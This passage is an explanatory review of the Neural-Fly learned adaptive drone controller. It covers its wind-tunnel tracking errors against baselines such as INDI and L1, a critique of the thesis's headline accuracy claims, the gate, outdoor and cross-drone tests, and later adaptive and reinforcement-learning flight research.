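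Neural-Lander's theorem assumes a limit on the error of a fixed network. Neural-Fly's theorem depends instead on the error that remains after the best choice of coefficients, which should be much smaller in wind. Shi doesn't calculate this error or the constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ for the drone, so the theorem gives no figure in centimetres. The theorem also treats $\phi$ as a function of position and velocity only, while the real network also takes in motor commands. Shi relies on the fixed-point argument from Neural-Lander to handle them.

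### Wind-tunnel tests

The tests took place at Caltech in front of a wall of 1,296 separately controlled fans. The drone weighed 2.6 kilograms and ran the position controller 50 times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. The drone flew each lap of a figure-8, 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, in 6.28 seconds. After a warm-up lap, the team measured six laps in each wind. The strongest wind was 12.1 metres per second, twice the fastest in the training data.

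All the controllers used the same feedback gains and differed in how they estimated the residual force. The nonlinear baseline used an integral term. INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) and $\mathcal{L}_1$ adaptive control estimate the force from the drone's measured motion, without a model of what causes it. Neural-Fly-Constant kept Neural-Fly's update law but replaced the network with a constant, and Neural-Fly-Transfer used a network trained on data from another drone. The mean tracking errors, in centimetres, were as follows.

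| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 8.5 ± 2.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear baseline | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly-Constant | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly-Transfer | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

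Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind condition. The comparison with Neural-Fly-Constant best shows what the network adds, because the two methods are otherwise identical. The network reduced the error by 42 percent in still air, 22 percent at 12.1 metres per second and 43 percent in the varying wind.

O'Connell and colleagues explain the pattern with recordings of the estimated forces. INDI, $\mathcal{L}_1$ and Neural-Fly-Constant can only react to a force after it appears, so their estimates lag slightly, and making them react faster would amplify sensor noise. On a figure-8, the drone's own turns keep changing the force, and a trained network predicts those changes without waiting for a measurement. Neural-Fly's predictions were less accurate in winds stronger than those in its training data, which fits its smaller advantage at 12.1 metres per second.

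The varying wind was a limited test of gusts. It rose and fell once every 6.28 seconds, exactly the time of one lap, so the drone met the same wind at the same point on every lap. Random gusts would test many more combinations of wind and manoeuvre.

### The headline claims

In the thesis's introduction, Shi writes that Neural-Fly achieves an average error "down to 3cm in gusty wind conditions up to 12m/s" and improves on baselines by an order of magnitude. The table doesn't support either claim as worded. The 3-centimetre error was in still air. It rose to 6.9 centimetres in the varying wind and 8.7 at 12.1 metres per second. Neural-Fly's errors were 2.5 to 4.1 times smaller than the nonlinear baseline's, not ten times, and the gap to the other baselines was usually narrower. Shi may have been comparing Neural-Fly with a plain PID controller, which appears in one of the thesis's graphs but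 not in the table.

The paper's own summary is more careful, with average improvements of 66 percent over the nonlinear baseline, 42 percent over $\mathcal{L}_1$ and 35 percent over INDI. These figures roughly match the table, but the improvement over INDI ranges from 54 percent in still air to 14 percent at 12.1 metres per second. In the strongest wind, where a better controller would matter most, Neural-Fly was 1.4 centimetres more accurate than INDI, which needs no training data.

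INDI also ran on hardware that doesn't suit it. In earlier work by its developers, it had a root-mean-square error of 6.6 centimetres on a drone flying at up to 12.9 metres per second, with 500 control updates a second and optical sensors on the motors. The Caltech drone updated its controls a tenth as often and had no such sensors. The table therefore shows which method works best on ordinary hardware, which was the team's aim, but not which would work best on a racing drone.

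### Gates, outdoor flight and a different drone

In another test, the drone, which is 85 centimetres wide, flew through gates 110 centimetres wide, with a smallest clearance of about 10 centimetres. It flew at up to 2.7 metres per second, in a steady wind of 3.1 metres per second and in one that varied between 1.3 and 4.9. These winds were within the range of the training data. In a wind of 12.1 metres per second, the mean error alone would have used up most of the clearance. The team reports gate flights only for Neural-Fly, so the test doesn't show whether INDI would have hit the gate.

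Outdoors, in wind of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice the error in a similar wind in the tunnel. The drone used GPS instead of motion capture, so its position and force measurements were less precise.

The transfer test gave perhaps the most surprising result. The other drone, an Intel Aero, was much smaller, at 1.4 kilograms, and had untilted motors. Yet using the network trained on its data increased the error on the larger drone by only 0.5 to 1.1 centimetres, and beat every baseline in every wind. Shi concludes that the learned representation doesn't depend on the vehicle. That claim is too strong for a test with two quadrotors, in which training on the larger drone's own data always gave a better result. The test does suggest that much of what $\phi$ learns is common to quadrotors and that the coefficients can account for many of the differences.

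### Later work on adaptive flight

Shi writes that Neural-Fly updates only a few coefficients because adapting a whole network on board as fast as the control loop runs was "still impossible" and could produce unpredictable outputs. He later co-wrote *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024), which updates every layer in flight and includes a stability proof. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) also learns a robot's dynamics during operation and combines this with a controller that plans ahead, which Neural-Fly's developers had named as future work.

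Another limitation is that DAIML requires each piece of training data to be labelled with the wind it came from. These labels are easy to get with a wall of fans but hard to get outdoors. *Hierarchical Meta-learning-based Adaptive Controller* (2023) presents a method that doesn't need them, and which tracked better than Neural-Fly when small Crazyflie drones faced unlabelled disturbances.

*MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) took a similar step for ground vehicles, training its network on continuous drives across mixed terrain. The network also receives features from camera images, so its prediction can change when the ground looks different. The coefficients account for differences that don't show up in the images, since deep and shallow sand can look the same. On outdoor slopes, a tracked vehicle and a car-like robot followed their paths better with this method than with an adaptive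 controller that had no camera input. *Coordinated Control of Deformation and Flight for Morphing Aircraft via Meta-Learning* (2025) applies DAIML itself to an aircraft that changes its wingspan, treating wingspan instead of wind as the changing condition.

Strong wind remains difficult. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026) compares a DAIML-based controller with one that adds a learned correction to a physical model of the rotors. The task was to trace a circle while pressing against a wall. DAIML was accurate at 4 and 8 metres per second, but at 12 the circle became distorted and the contact force less steady. The controller with the rotor model did best at 12. Hsieh and colleagues' result for close formations also suggests putting more known physics into the force model.

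Researchers have also applied in-flight adaptation to changes in the drone itself. According to *NMPC-based Unified Posture Manipulation and Thrust Vectoring for Agile and Fault-Tolerant Flight* (2025), O'Connell and colleagues later built a learning-based controller that copes with degraded motors using very few sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested a controller in simulation with weakened motors. It succeeded in 95 percent of trials, compared with 86 percent for existing adaptation methods.

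The main alternative to Neural-Fly's approach is reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the control task by trial and error, usually in simulation. Shi objects that one common form of it, training across many random conditions, produces good average performance but not precise control in any one condition. Newer methods weaken this objection because they adapt during flight. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), one network estimates the wind from the drone's motion, to within about 0.4 metres per second, and passes the estimate to a learned controller. In simulated winds of 4 to 12 metres per second, this reduced horizontal error by 48 percent compared with a basic controller without wind information. Even in strong wind, only about half of the gain came from knowing the wind, and the rest came from the learned controller.

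Evidence from real drones is more limited. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that gusts added only 1.6 centimetres to a Crazyflie's error, but the gusts reached just 2.5 metres per second. However, learned controllers have been transferred between many more drones than the two quadrotors in Neural-Fly's test. *RAPTOR* (2025) condenses 1,000 separately trained controllers into one network that commands the motors directly, and its developers flew it on 10 different quadrotors without retraining.
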